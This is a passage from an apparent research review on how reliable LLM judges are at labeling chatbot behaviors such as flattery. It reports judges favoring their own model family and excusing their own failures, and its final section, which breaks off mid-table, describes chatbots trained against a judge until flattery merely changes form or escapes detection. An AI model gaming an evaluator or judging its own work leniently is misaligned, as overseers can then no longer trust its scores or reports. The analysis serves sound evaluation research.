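*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models judge how two sentences were related, for instance whether one followed from the other or contradicted it. The correct answer was taken to be the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel had 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, effective votes. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never agree on a wrong answer. A third of the sentence pairs came from those that most divided the human raters, so some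 of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

More accurate judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different developers. On one benchmark, each picked the better of two replies 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. On comparisons from a safety dataset, their average accuracy was only 71%, and the effective number of judges was again about 1.4. Hossain and colleagues caution that this number describes lost information and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

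Disagreement between judges is therefore more informative than agreement. If two judges label the same reply differently, at least one has misapplied the definition or the definition is unclear. If they agree, a researcher still needs outside evidence, such as human labels, because judges can start to agree more with each other without agreeing more with people. Han and Kim found this when they rewrote unclear criteria.

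### Reliability coefficients borrowed from exams

Educational testing offers statistics that seem to require neither human labels nor a second judge. Classical test theory treats a score as a true value plus error and estimates how much of the variation in scores is error. One of its statistics, the Kuder-Richardson coefficient (KR-20), measures whether students who get one question right tend to get the others right too. When KR-20 is applied to a judge, the replies take the place of students and the items on a yes-or-no checklist take the place of questions.

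*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that KR-20, a measure of internal consistency, may reveal almost nothing about an LLM judge. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions so that the correct verdict on each of ten checklist items was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged them and returned usable verdicts for 180, with errors on 4.72% of the items. KR-20 was 0.5223 for its verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. Anyone who took 0.52 as the judge's reliability would consider it mediocre, even though a perfect judge would have scored about the same.

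KR-20 depends heavily on how much the replies differ. In Zhu's simulations, a judge with a fixed error rate of 4.72% had an average KR-20 anywhere from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on the spread of the replies. If all the replies satisfy about the same number of items, KR-20 has few consistent differences to measure. A researcher who scored ten companionship traits in replies from one gushing chatbot and one curt chatbot would probably get a high value, but the same judge would probably get a low value on five chatbots with similar manners.

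Some judge errors can raise the coefficient. A halo effect, which may explain the judges' excitement ratings in Rehani and colleagues' study, would make ratings more similar across items than they should be.

Zhu found the same problem with two other borrowed statistics, which are meant for pass-or-fail decisions. Across four pass marks, the judge's decisions were correct 90% to 96% of the time. But even when every verdict was correct, the dependability index was only 0.54 to 0.68 and Livingston-Lewis accuracy was 0.75 to 0.85. These statistics don't measure how often the judge is right, though they are useful for other questions about a checklist, such as whether a reply that passed would also pass with a different sample of items.

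Zhu recommends reporting the judge's errors directly. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the items that were missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those that were present, so it was clearly too lenient. Of its 85 errors, 25 came from 5 of the 130 checklist lines, so a developer could start by rewriting those lines. Finding these errors requires known answers, which the borrowed statistics had seemed to make unnecessary.

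### Planted differences

Researchers can test a judge against known answers by creating the behavior themselves. Gupta and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 or Sonnet 3.7 standing instructions to show one of ten quirks, such as flattery, emotional bonding with the user or steadily increasing enthusiasm. Bloom then generated 50 conversations with each instructed model and 50 with the same model uninstructed, and repeated this three times. The judge scored the conversations without seeing the instructions, and the researchers counted how many scored 7 or above.

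The scores clearly separated the instructed model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, but when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one. If their reading is right, the lack of separation is evidence that the judge's scores are accurate.

The test covers the whole procedure, including the model that plays the user, so a poor result may not be caused by the judge. When GPT-5 ran the conversations, the quirk of increasing enthusiasm raised the average score by about one point, compared with about six when other models ran them. A good result doesn't show that a behavior is well defined, because the instructions that planted the behavior used the same description that Bloom used to generate and judge the tests.

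Gupta and colleagues also labeled 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviors. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a Spearman (rank) correlation of 0.86 with theirs, the highest of the judges they compared, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. With 40 transcripts, the margin of error for the 0.86 runs from roughly 0.75 to 0.93. Three or four transcripts per behavior are too few to show whether the judge is good at scoring flattery in particular.

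They add that they had refined the judging prompts using these two models' mistakes, which is probably part of the reason the two did best. They finished the prompts before labeling the 40 transcripts, which is better than tuning on the test itself. Still, 0.86 is the best result from several judges, and the prompts had been adjusted to suit the judge that achieved it. Anyone using Bloom with a different judge or a new behavior should expect a lower figure until they have checked.

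Opus 4.1 agreed with the human labels most consistently at the low and high ends of the scale. Gupta and colleagues consider the ends the important part of the scale because they count only scores of 7 and above. That is reasonable if most conversations score far from the cutoff. But if many score around 6 or 7, the reported rate depends on scores in the range where the judge agreed with the human labels less consistently. Huang and colleagues also found that judges disagreed most about conversations with middling average scores. Some of that pattern follows from the arithmetic, because an average can be near 1 or 10 only if the judges nearly agree.

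A judge that passes a test on extreme cases may still fail on borderline ones. Suppose a judge detects only blatant flattery, such as calling a user a genius. A model instructed to flatter does this in 90% of its replies and the ordinary model in 2%, so the judge separates them easily. Now suppose two real models both flatter blatantly in 5% of replies, but one adds subtle, undeserved praise in 10% of replies and the other in 40%. The judge gives both a flattery rate of 5%. Most comparisons between commercial chatbots probably resemble the second case.

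*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports a test of this kind for sycophancy, using replies produced under three sycophantic conditions, an anti-sycophantic one and an ordinary baseline. A GPT-4o-mini judge gave the sycophantic conditions average scores of 0.87 to 0.94 on an overall index, against 0.35 for the baseline. When asked which of the five conditions a reply came from, it was right 57.8% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. It identified 92.2% of the anti-sycophantic replies but labeled 51% of the replies from one sycophantic condition as another. The replies in those two conditions may have been hard for anyone to tell apart, but a judge like this would still be a poor choice for showing that a developer had replaced one kind of sycophancy with another.

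Weaker versions of the planted behavior would make the test more demanding. Huang and colleagues made 16 predictions about how their judges would rank artificial models with known traits, and 13 were correct. In a similar study of flattery, researchers could instruct one model to overpraise slightly and another to overpraise in only one reply out of ten, then find the smallest difference the judge detects.

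### Minimal edits

The most precise way to test a judge is to change one detail at a time. Chen and colleagues, whose stuck thermometer showed that a consistent measure can be worthless, propose using two kinds of edit. Harmless edits leave the correct label as it was, and meaningful edits change it. Researchers then calculate two quantities:

**invariance (S) = harmless edits after which the judge's label stays the same ÷ all harmless edits**

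**construct sensitivity (R) = meaningful edits after which the judge's label changes ÷ all meaningful edits**

A good judge scores close to 1 on both. The two scores come from separate sets of edits, so neither implies the other. A judge that always gives the same label has an S of 1 and an R of 0, while one that changes its label whenever the text changes has an S of 0 and an R of 1. Repeat runs and paraphrase tests measure only the kind of steadiness that S describes, so even a perfect result leaves R unknown. A high R also means little without S, because it could come from a judge that reacts to every change.

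Chen and colleagues tested whether seven AI judges could tell when a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. If a study found that a drug may help older patients, for example, one kind of meaningful edit would widen the claim to all patients, and another would make it more certain by deleting "may". Harmless edits changed the formatting, the tone or the order of clauses. Three people compared the two versions of each sentence without knowing which was the original. The researchers kept an edit only if a majority agreed that it had the intended effect, so no model decided the right answer.

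The researchers asked each judge for a graded score, then chose a cutoff for a changed verdict that kept S, the share of harmless edits that left the verdict unchanged, at 0.90 or higher. On average, S was 0.945, but R, the share of meaningful edits that changed the verdict, was only 0.319. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest R, at 0.561. Meta's Llama 4 Scout had an S of 0.979 and an R of 0.093, so it would have looked excellent in a test of consistency alone. Deleting a hedge changed the verdict only 21% of the time, while extending a claim to a new field changed it 45% of the time.

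With a looser cutoff, the judges would have detected more of the meaningful edits but also reacted to more of the harmless ones. Most of the judges were also small, inexpensive models. More importantly, the study concerned scientific overclaiming, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether judges are equally insensitive to other constructs. The figure of 0.319 is therefore not an estimate for sycophancy or flattery, but it is a reason to measure R for those labels, particularly since fair praise and flattery can also differ by only a word or two.

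### A pair of edits for flattery

Suppose flattery means praise that the user's work doesn't deserve. A teacher tells a chatbot what it will cost to hire coaches for a school trip and asks what it thinks. The chatbot replies, "Great job, you got this exactly right." This exchange has three versions, and only the teacher's figures differ between them.

| Version | Coaches | Price of each | Total the teacher gives | Correct label |
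|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | $400 | $1,200 | Not flattery |
| Harmless edit | 4 | $400 | $1,600 | Not flattery |
| Meaningful edit | 3 | $400 | $1,300 | Flattery |

The harmless edit changes more of the text than the meaningful one, so a judge can't succeed by reacting to the amount of change. It has to check whether the work deserves the praise. A judge that treats "great job" as flattery wherever it appears would give all three versions the same label, which is right for the harmless edit and wrong for the meaningful one. Over many such examples, its S would be 1 and its R 0.

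Researchers should edit the reply too. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates sycophantic agreement, in which a model echoes a claim that contradicts the answer it would otherwise give, from sycophantic praise, in which it flatters the user directly. In the example with the wrong total of $1,300, researchers could change the chatbot's reply from "Great job, you got this exactly right" to "Yes, that's right." The new reply is just as mistaken but contains no praise, so it isn't flattery under this definition. A judge that still labels it flattery is probably reacting to the error. This test doesn't show whether the chatbot was being sycophantic or had simply added wrongly. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* addresses this problem by using only questions that the model answers correctly when the user hasn't offered an opinion.

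The correct label is easy to establish for arithmetic, but most praise concerns essays, plans and poems. For a competent but ordinary poem, "a promising draft" might be fair and "ready to publish" might be flattery. People would have to decide whether replacing one phrase with the other changes the label, and they may not agree. In Chen and colleagues' study, annotators could not agree that adding detail to a sentence was harmless, so the researchers had to drop those edits. Whether an edit is harmless also depends on the category. Adding "I loved reading it" may not change a flattery label, but it should change the label for human-like behavior because it implies that the chatbot has feelings.

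High values of S and R don't guarantee correct labels, because both measure only whether a label changed. A judge that labeled every flattering reply honest and every honest reply flattering would score 1 on both. Researchers therefore also need to check the labels on the original replies, which again requires either known answers or people to supply them.

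## Bias toward the judge's own model family

A judge can do well on repeat runs, planted examples and minimal edits and still label some target models more leniently than others. The third premise in the argument from a label to a safety claim is that, when two chatbots are compared, the judge's errors don't favor either one. This premise is most obviously threatened when the judge is related to one of the targets. ELEPHANT has this problem because GPT-4o labeled its own replies as well as its competitors'. INTIMA avoided it by using a Qwen-3 judge to label replies from four other developers' models.

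Zheng and colleagues raised the possibility of this bias in 2023, in an early study of model judges. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models can recognize their own writing and tend to favor it. Later work has mostly addressed how to measure the bias, which is difficult.

### What favoritism can be confused with

Self-preference is a judge's undue leniency toward its own outputs, and family preference is undue leniency toward outputs of models from the same developer's line. A low rate of flags on these outputs doesn't by itself show either bias. The judge may be equally lenient toward all models, or the model being judged may behave better than others, in which case the low rate is correct.

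In an invented example, companies A and B each make a chatbot and a judge. Each judge labels the same replies from both chatbots for flattery.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A labels as flattery | 10% | 20% |
| Judge B labels as flattery | 20% | 24% |

Judge A flags flattery in its own company's chatbot, chatbot A, half as often as in the competitor's, chatbot B. Some of that gap is probably real, since judge B also finds less flattery in chatbot A. Judge A is also more lenient in general, because it flags fewer of chatbot B's replies than judge B does. But it is 10 points more lenient than judge B on chatbot A and only 4 points more lenient on chatbot B. This 6-point difference depends on which judge is paired with which chatbot.

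These four numbers can't show which judge is biased. Judge A may be too lenient toward chatbot A, or judge B toward chatbot B. A judge from an unrelated company would help. If it found a gap of 4 points between the chatbots, judge A would look like the biased one, and if it found 10 points, judge B would.

### Separating family preference from quality

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that a simple measure of this bias can be badly wrong. The study used models from Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, four families with public weights. A judge from each family compared replies from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge scored its own replies, so any such bias was toward other models in its family.

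Each comparison shares one point between two replies. A family's support from a judge is the average share its replies receive, so a judge's support for the four families always averages 50%. Awuni and colleagues split each figure into parts, which in simplified form are:

**support from a judge for a family = 50% + the family's quality + the judge's affinity for that family**

Quality here means how well a family does on average across all the judges. Affinity is the remainder specific to one pairing of judge and family. Both are centered on zero, so the quality terms sum to zero across the four families, and so do each judge's affinities.

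The natural way to look for bias is to take one judge and compare its support for its own family with its average support for the other three. Since the terms add up to zero, the other three families' average is minus one third of the judge's own family's value. Subtracting it gives:

**own family − other families, same judge = 4/3 × (quality + affinity)**

Quality is still in the result, so a judge from a strong family will look biased even if it is perfectly fair. The alternative is to take one family and compare the support it gets from its own judge with the support it gets from the other three judges. All four judges are scoring the same replies, so the quality term is the same on both sides and cancels:

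**own judge − other judges, same family = 4/3 × affinity**

The table shows both calculations, in percentage points of support.

| Family | Support from its own judge | That judge's support for other families | Other judges' support for this family | Comparing families | Comparing judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0 | 46.0 | 54.4 | 16.0 | 7.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3 | 48.6 | 45.9 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
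| Llama | 54.2 | 48.6 | 50.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Yi | 49.7 | 50.1 | 42.1 | −0.4 | 7.6 |

The Qwen and Yi judges each rated their own family's replies 7.6 points higher than other judges did. Comparing each judge's ratings of its own family with its ratings of other families makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge look fair, because Qwen's replies were the strongest of the four families and Yi's the weakest. Across the four families, this second measure had a correlation of 0.95 with a standard estimate of model ability, so it mostly measured ability.

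The corrected lifts range from 3.4 to 8.4 points and average 6.7. The extra support could still be deserved, because a Yi judge might notice real strengths in Yi's replies that the other judges miss. Awuni and colleagues checked this by adding human preferences to their statistical model, and the family effect did not shrink, which is some evidence against that explanation. But the two human raters agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons, so the check could have missed smaller differences in quality.

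The size of the effect is also less certain than its direction. Without the Qwen judge, the average lift fell from 6.7 to 3.7 points. When Awuni and colleagues repeated the judging with smaller models on 66 of the prompts, the average was almost unchanged at 6.6, but the lifts for Qwen and Llama were no longer clearly above zero. Swapping the order of the replies changed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons. The researchers counted those as ties, which reduces any measured preference. Among the comparisons where the winner stayed the same, the lift was about 21 points, but these are a selected group, so that figure is not a better estimate.

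Measuring this bias requires a further correction when the judge labels one reply at a time. The total number of flags isn't fixed, so a generally lenient judge can flag every family less often. Comparing judges on one family controls for that family's quality but not for this leniency. The extra subtraction in the flattery example corrects for it by removing the judge's leniency toward other families.

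### Why hiding the model's name does little

Judges usually don't know which model wrote a reply. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this prevents favoritism, using eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen line. The models answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then scored and ranked all eight answers to each question, with the models' names hidden.

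Like Awuni and colleagues, they hold the answer fixed and change the judge. Their main measure is the average rank that the other seven judges gave an answer, minus the rank given by the model that wrote it. Judges ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, and all eight showed this effect.

For 200 of the questions, Ansari and colleagues repeated the ranking with each answer labeled with the name of the model that wrote it. The bias fell slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15. Judges evidently don't need the name to favor their own family, and showing it may have led some of them to judge a little more carefully.

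The study also shows how much depends on the measure. The table gives three measures for four of the judges.

| Judge | Positions closer to first than other judges placed it | Score compared with other judges' (0 to 5 scale) | Competing answers it ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
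| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

Claude Opus 5 looks heavily biased in the last column, but the panel as a whole also ranked its answers first by a wide margin. The Qwen judges look less biased there because their answers were the weakest of the eight, yet both ranked them higher than the other judges did. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges gave them, but still ranked them more than two positions higher than those judges did. This can happen when a strict judge marks down all the answers, but marks down its competitors' answers more than its own.

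All these comparisons use other models as the standard. They show that judges favor their own model family more than other judges do, but the study can't show how far each judge is from a correct clinical ranking because the doctors' review of the answers was incomplete.

If the name isn't the cause, something in the text must be. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each reply was to each judge, meaning the probability the judge would have given to each successive token (a word or part of a word). The average was about 50% per token for replies from the judge's own family and 25% for the others. Adding predictability to their statistical model shrank the same-family effect by 61%, and the remaining effect was still significant. They do not claim that predictability caused that 61%. Shared training could both make a reply easier to predict and lead the judge to rate it more favorably.

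Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found less support for this explanation. Judges were more lenient toward their own replies even among those they found most predictable, by a factor of 1.48 on coding problems but only 1.03 on medical conversations. Whether a judge recognized its own work seemed to matter more. When a judge correctly guessed that it had written a piece of code, it was 1.88 times as likely to excuse failures in that code as failures in code by unrelated models. When it didn't recognize its own code, it was harsher on that code than on unrelated models' code (0.72 times as likely to excuse failures). Replies that a judge recognizes may also differ in other ways, such as length, so this doesn't settle the cause either.

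One plausible cause of this bias in behavioral labels is that the judge shares the target model's habits. A judge trained to end its own replies with "I'm here whenever you need me" may treat that line as ordinary courtesy in a reply from a model in the same family, while another judge would label it as an attempt to keep the user talking. Removing the target model's name would not prevent this.

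### Bias on criteria with a checkable answer

Pombal and colleagues tested whether judges show favoritism even when the criteria are clear, using tasks where a program can verify the answer. The benchmarks included IFEval, which has instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench, which has programming problems with test cases. Twelve models each produced answers, then judged whether every answer met each criterion or would pass each test.

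They looked only at criteria that an answer had failed, and calculated how often the judge let the failure through:

**overestimation rate = failed criteria that the judge marks as met ÷ all criteria that the model failed**

**overestimation ratio = rate for the judge's own answers ÷ average rate for unrelated models' answers**

Dividing by the rate for unrelated models removes the effect of general leniency, because a judge that excuses half of every model's failures has a ratio of 1. Counting only real failures removes the advantage of a model whose answers are mostly right. The table gives GPT-5's results. For HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with no answer key, the standard was a majority vote of five judges.

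| Benchmark | GPT-5's own failures that it missed | Average for unrelated models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 7 of 32 (21.9%) | 14.9% | 1.47 (0.48 to 2.53) |
| LiveCodeBench | 128 of 337 (38.0%) | 1.9% | 20.15 (16.57 to 24.58) |
| HealthBench | 998 of 12,054 (8.3%) | 5.4% | 1.54 (1.44 to 1.64) |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge on LiveCodeBench, at 97%, but it was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass a failed response of its own as one from an unrelated model. Its accuracy could still be high because its own failures were a tiny part of everything it judged. Overall accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a judge treats all the models it judges alike.

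The ratio of 20 is large partly because GPT-5 almost never missed other models' failures. A strong model's mistakes are also subtler, so they are harder for anyone to catch. When Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one strong model at a time, the ratio was between about 5 and 19, and it stayed between 5 and 12 when they used only tests that both models had failed. The difficulty of the mistakes therefore explains some of the ratio but not most of it.

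"Self-preference" may also be a misleading name for what happened here. If GPT-5 misread a problem when writing its code, it would probably misread it the same way when judging, and pass the code without any preference for its own work. This would distort a comparison just as badly. With companionship labels, a chatbot could similarly fail to detect that a remark discourages a user from seeing friends, both when writing the remark and when judging it.

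Not every judge showed the bias. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but Pombal and colleagues count only two of those ratios as statistically significant. On LiveCodeBench, most judges clearly favored themselves, but Qwen's largest model and two of the three Gemma models did not.

### Criteria about tone and unwanted behavior

HealthBench is closer to behavioral labeling because its criteria include things like tone. On this benchmark, six of the 12 judges missed their own failures significantly more often than other models' failures, four did so significantly less often, and two showed no clear difference. The four that missed their own failures less often were both Llama models, the smallest Qwen model and Claude Haiku. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, missed 17% of its own failures and 24% of other models'.

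To see how this affects a published result, Pombal and colleagues compared the overall scores each judge gave with the majority vote, after subtracting the judge's average leniency. Gemma 3 4B raised its own score by almost 11 points out of 100, while GPT-5, a far better judge, raised its own by 4 to 5. Gemma 3 4B also overscored the larger models in its family, the 12B by about 8 points and the 27B by about 6. Family preference therefore doesn't necessarily cancel out when all the models being compared belong to the judge's family. A developer who used Gemma 3 4B to compare these three models would give the smallest an unearned advantage of several points over the others.

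The two measures sometimes gave conflicting results for the same judge. Claude Haiku wrongly passed its own failures less often than other models' failures (a ratio of 0.90), yet raised its own overall score by about one point. Gemma 3 12B had a ratio slightly above 1 but lowered its own score by two points. The measures can differ because the ratio covers only failures that the judge passed, while the score also reflects successes that it wrongly rejected and gives some criteria more weight. The ratio also depends on which models are used for comparison. When Pombal and colleagues compared Claude Haiku only with models of similar quality, its ratio rose from 0.90 to 1.13, so the same verdicts now showed leniency toward itself instead of harshness.

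They also found that two kinds of criteria make a judge more lenient toward itself in particular: negative criteria, which describe something a reply should not do, and criteria tagged with certain themes, including communication and emergency referrals. This is a concern for behavioral categories, because most of them are negative criteria about how a chatbot communicates. A judge favors a model from its own family on a label such as flattery or isolation when it fails to flag that behavior in the model's replies.

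The evidence for this is limited. Negative criteria raised the odds that a judge would excuse a failure by only 8% more for its own replies than for others'. The estimate for the communication theme was much larger, a factor of 6.5, but its interval runs from about 1.1 to 38. Criteria that graded communication quality, which might seem the most relevant, showed no extra effect. These results are a good reason to test behavioral labels for family preference, but they don't establish how large it would be.

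### Studies that found little or no effect

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) covers categories much like the ones in this field. It has 500 prompts about risks to children, including emotional dependency on a chatbot and treating it as a person. Three judges (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) scored replies from seven models, including themselves. The researchers compared the failure rates each judge gave and saw no strong sign that judges favored their own family.

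In the same paper, Krishna-Kumar and colleagues did find this bias with a regression on 7,489 individual verdicts. After allowing for each judge's strictness and each target model's overall failure rate, they estimated that a judge had about 30% lower odds of calling a reply unacceptable if it came from the judge's own family. For example, if an unrelated judge would fail 30% of a model's replies, a judge from the model's own family would fail about 23%.

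They describe this bias as modest because it barely affected the order of the models. GPT-5.4 failed 58% of the prompts and Claude Opus 4.6 failed 7%, a gap too large for a bias of this size to close. But Gemini, Grok and Kimi each failed between 31.9% and 33.6%. If Gemini had been the only judge, the bias could easily have put Gemini well ahead of the other two. It didn't in the published results, partly because Gemini's scores had a weight of only 5% in the panel.

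The second study, *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025), covers AI agents rather than conversation. It gave agents tasks in which breaking a rule would help them reach a target. In one, falsifying patient records would help fill a clinical trial. Four judges rated each run, and the median rating decided whether the agent had misbehaved. A judge's rating didn't count if the same model had produced the run. Including those ratings would have changed the verdict on 6 of 318 runs (1.9%) but not the ranking of the models.

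The effect on the final result is small, but a median is designed to limit the influence of any one judge, so a biased fourth vote can change the outcome only when the other three are divided. All six changes would have turned a violation into an acceptable run, in favor of the judge's own model. The next table shows the share of runs each judge labeled as misbehavior.

| Judge | Its verdict on its own runs | The other judges' verdict on them | Difference, own runs | Difference, other models' runs | Own minus other |
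|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18.8% | 21.2% | −2.5 | +4.0 | −6.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 59.0% | 62.8% | −3.8 | +3.6 | −7.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.8% | 43.8% | −5.0 | −1.5 | −3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 | −1.5 | +1.5 |

GPT-5.5 and Grok were more lenient than the other judges on their own runs and stricter on everyone else's, so looking only at their own runs understates the contrast. Gemini was somewhat lenient in general. The other judges found no violations by Claude's agent, so Claude had none to excuse and its row isn't evidence of fairness. The numbers are small throughout. On their own runs, the judges differed from the others by two runs for GPT-5.5, three for Grok and four for Gemini. Li, Fung and colleagues don't treat the contrasts in the last column as formal estimates.

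*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) reports the clearest null result. Finke and Casper asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and had judges score how favorable each answer was. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI gave more favorable answers about their own company than about others. The researchers then tested whether the judges were partial in a similar way and found no effect. They interpret this as evidence that the judges were impartial, and don't find it surprising because the judges weren't told which model wrote each answer.

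That explanation is weak given what Ansari and colleagues found about hidden names, but the result may well be right. The judges rated how favorably an answer described a company, using a detailed scoring guide for each type of question. A familiar style probably matters less for that than for choosing the best medical answer. Only one judge rated each answer, so the test had to rely on statistical adjustment instead of comparing two judges on the same text.

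### Why the results differ

These studies disagree less than their summaries suggest, because they report different things. Ansari and colleagues test whether a judge treats its own answers differently. CAREBench and the constraint-violation benchmark mainly test whether such a difference would change their conclusions. Both found that individual judges were more lenient with themselves, but that this didn't affect the ranking. A judge can favor itself without changing the ranking when the targets' scores are far apart and several judges share the decision. Only *Corporate Loyalty* reports no partiality in the judges.

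The format of the task probably explains some of what is left. When judges rank answers or choose between them, they compare their own work directly with other answers, and the large effects in Ansari and colleagues' study come from rankings. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues compared formats using the same criteria and found much more self-preference when judges chose between two answers than when they checked each answer separately. This is mildly encouraging for behavioral labels, which judges usually assign to one reply at a time. But GPT-5's result on coding problems also came from checking answers separately, so that format does not reliably prevent self-preference.

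The type of task also matters, since GPT-5's ratio was 20 on code and about 1.5 elsewhere. Bias is harder to detect when failures are rare. GPT-5's ratio was almost the same on IFEval as on HealthBench, but the IFEval ratio was based on 32 failures, compared with 12,054 on HealthBench, so it could not be distinguished from no bias. A study of isolation labels, which are rare in most chatbots, would have the same problem.

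None of these studies tested family preference on flattery or companionship labels in more than one format. Researchers could do so by having judges from several families label single replies for flattery, then choose the more flattering reply from each pair. For now, CAREBench's estimate is probably the most relevant, and it implies a bias of several percentage points for a common behavior. A bias of that size is large enough to reverse a close comparison but too small to explain a fivefold difference between chatbots.

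### Choosing judges that are not related to the target

The simplest precaution is to exclude any judge related to the target, because excluding only the target model itself isn't enough. Li, Fung and colleagues removed GPT-5.5 from the panel for its own runs, but it still judged runs by OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. On coding problems, Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 was about 12 times as likely to excuse a failure by the larger gpt-oss model as one by an unrelated model. The ratio on HealthBench was only 1.37, so the size of the bias depends on the task, and researchers usually won't know it in advance.

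Excluding judges from scoring their own model family can also create a new imbalance, because different panels then score different targets. In the constraint-violation benchmark, GPT-5.5 and Grok were the two strictest judges, so the panel that scored either model's agents was missing one of them. When comparing two chatbots, it is better to use the same judges for both and to choose them from outside both families.

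This becomes impractical when a study covers every major developer, so researchers often use a mixed panel instead. Pombal and colleagues combined five judges from different families by majority vote. On LiveCodeBench, this reduced the ratio for GPT-5's answers from about 20 to about 4 and significantly reduced self-preference for three of the other four members. On IFEval, the reductions were too small to distinguish from chance. A panel with one judge per family also doesn't treat all targets equally if some judges are more partial than others, as Awuni and colleagues found for Gemma compared with Llama. It also doesn't help targets whose families have no judge on the panel, such as Grok and Kimi in CAREBench.

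The choice of judges on a panel can change the result. Awuni and colleagues found that panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates gave a different outcome from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. The judges' weights also matter. CAREBench has three judges, but Claude Opus 4.6 accounts for 70% of the score because that weighting agreed best with human labels. Equal weights lowered the agreement (kappa) from 0.55 to 0.50. The higher agreement may justify relying mostly on one judge, but readers should know about that reliance. When the researchers removed Opus from the panel, its own model was still among those with low failure rates.

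The most informative option is a crossed design, in which every judge labels the same replies from every target model. Researchers can then estimate each judge's general leniency and its extra leniency toward models from its own family, and correct for both without knowing the correct labels. This design requires several times as many labels, though a random sample of replies may be enough to estimate the bias. Researchers who can't collect that many labels could at least report their results again without the related judge.

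Crossed designs and mixed panels can detect only differences between judges. If every judge overlooks the same kind of flattery, they will all give favorable ratings to a chatbot that often uses it. Pombal and colleagues found signs of such shared errors. On criteria that every model had failed, where any "met" verdict was wrong, the judges agreed more often than chance on which failures to mark as "met". The same problem left Kohli's nine judges with about two effective votes.

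Company names also don't always show which models are related, because developers often train a new model on text written by another company's model. Earlier work found that judges can favor models trained on data the judges generated, an effect called preference leakage. A GPT judge could therefore favor a small company's chatbot that was trained on GPT replies, even though different companies developed the two models. Developers rarely publish enough about their training data for an outsider to rule this out.

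Human labels can reveal a bias that all the judges share if researchers collect enough labels for each chatbot. Overall agreement isn't enough, because a judge could match people on 90% of replies while missing a fifth of one chatbot's flattery and half of another's. Unequal errors like these can exaggerate, hide or reverse the real difference in how often the two chatbots flatter.

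## When models are fitted to the judge or the test

A judge's errors can also favor one chatbot because its developer used the judge's scores to build it. The fourth premise in the argument from a label to a safety claim is that nobody has fitted the target model to the judge or the test. A developer who sincerely wants less flattery may still break this premise by training a chatbot until the judge finds little flattery, without actually reducing it.

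### Four ways a labeled rate can fall

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a short story with sharp dialogue and a slow middle, and mentions that a writing group found the middle slow. The chatbot replies, "This is flawless." A judge labels this as flattery, defined as undeserved praise for the user's work. The developer then trains the chatbot to receive fewer flattery labels. The new reply could take any of these forms:

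| What changed | New reply |
|---|---|
| The behavior fell | "The dialogue is sharp, but the middle drags." |
| Only the wording changed | "I looked for something to fix and came up empty." |
| The behavior moved to an unlabeled form | "Your writing group doesn't get what you're doing." |
| The model overcorrected | "The middle drags. The ending is abrupt." |

If the judge flags none of these replies, they all lower the flattery rate equally. The judge would be wrong not to flag "came up empty", which is still undeserved praise. The remark on the writing group doesn't praise the story, so leaving it unflagged would be correct, but that reply still tells the writer what they want to hear and sets them against people who gave useful advice. The overcorrected reply also contains no flattery, but it doesn't tell the writer that the dialogue works.

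### Why training rewards the judge's mistakes

Training a chatbot on a judge's scores makes high-scoring replies more common, including those that score well only because the judge is wrong. In an invented example, a chatbot gives writers four types of reply. The judge flags 90% of the open flattery, 20% of the subtle flattery, 50% of the deserved praise and none of the replies without praise. In each round, the developer discards the flagged replies and trains the chatbot to produce the four types in the proportions found among the remaining replies.

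| Share of replies | Before training | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open flattery | 20% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Subtle flattery | 10% | 11.4% | 6.1% |
| Deserved praise | 20% | 14.3% | 1.2% |
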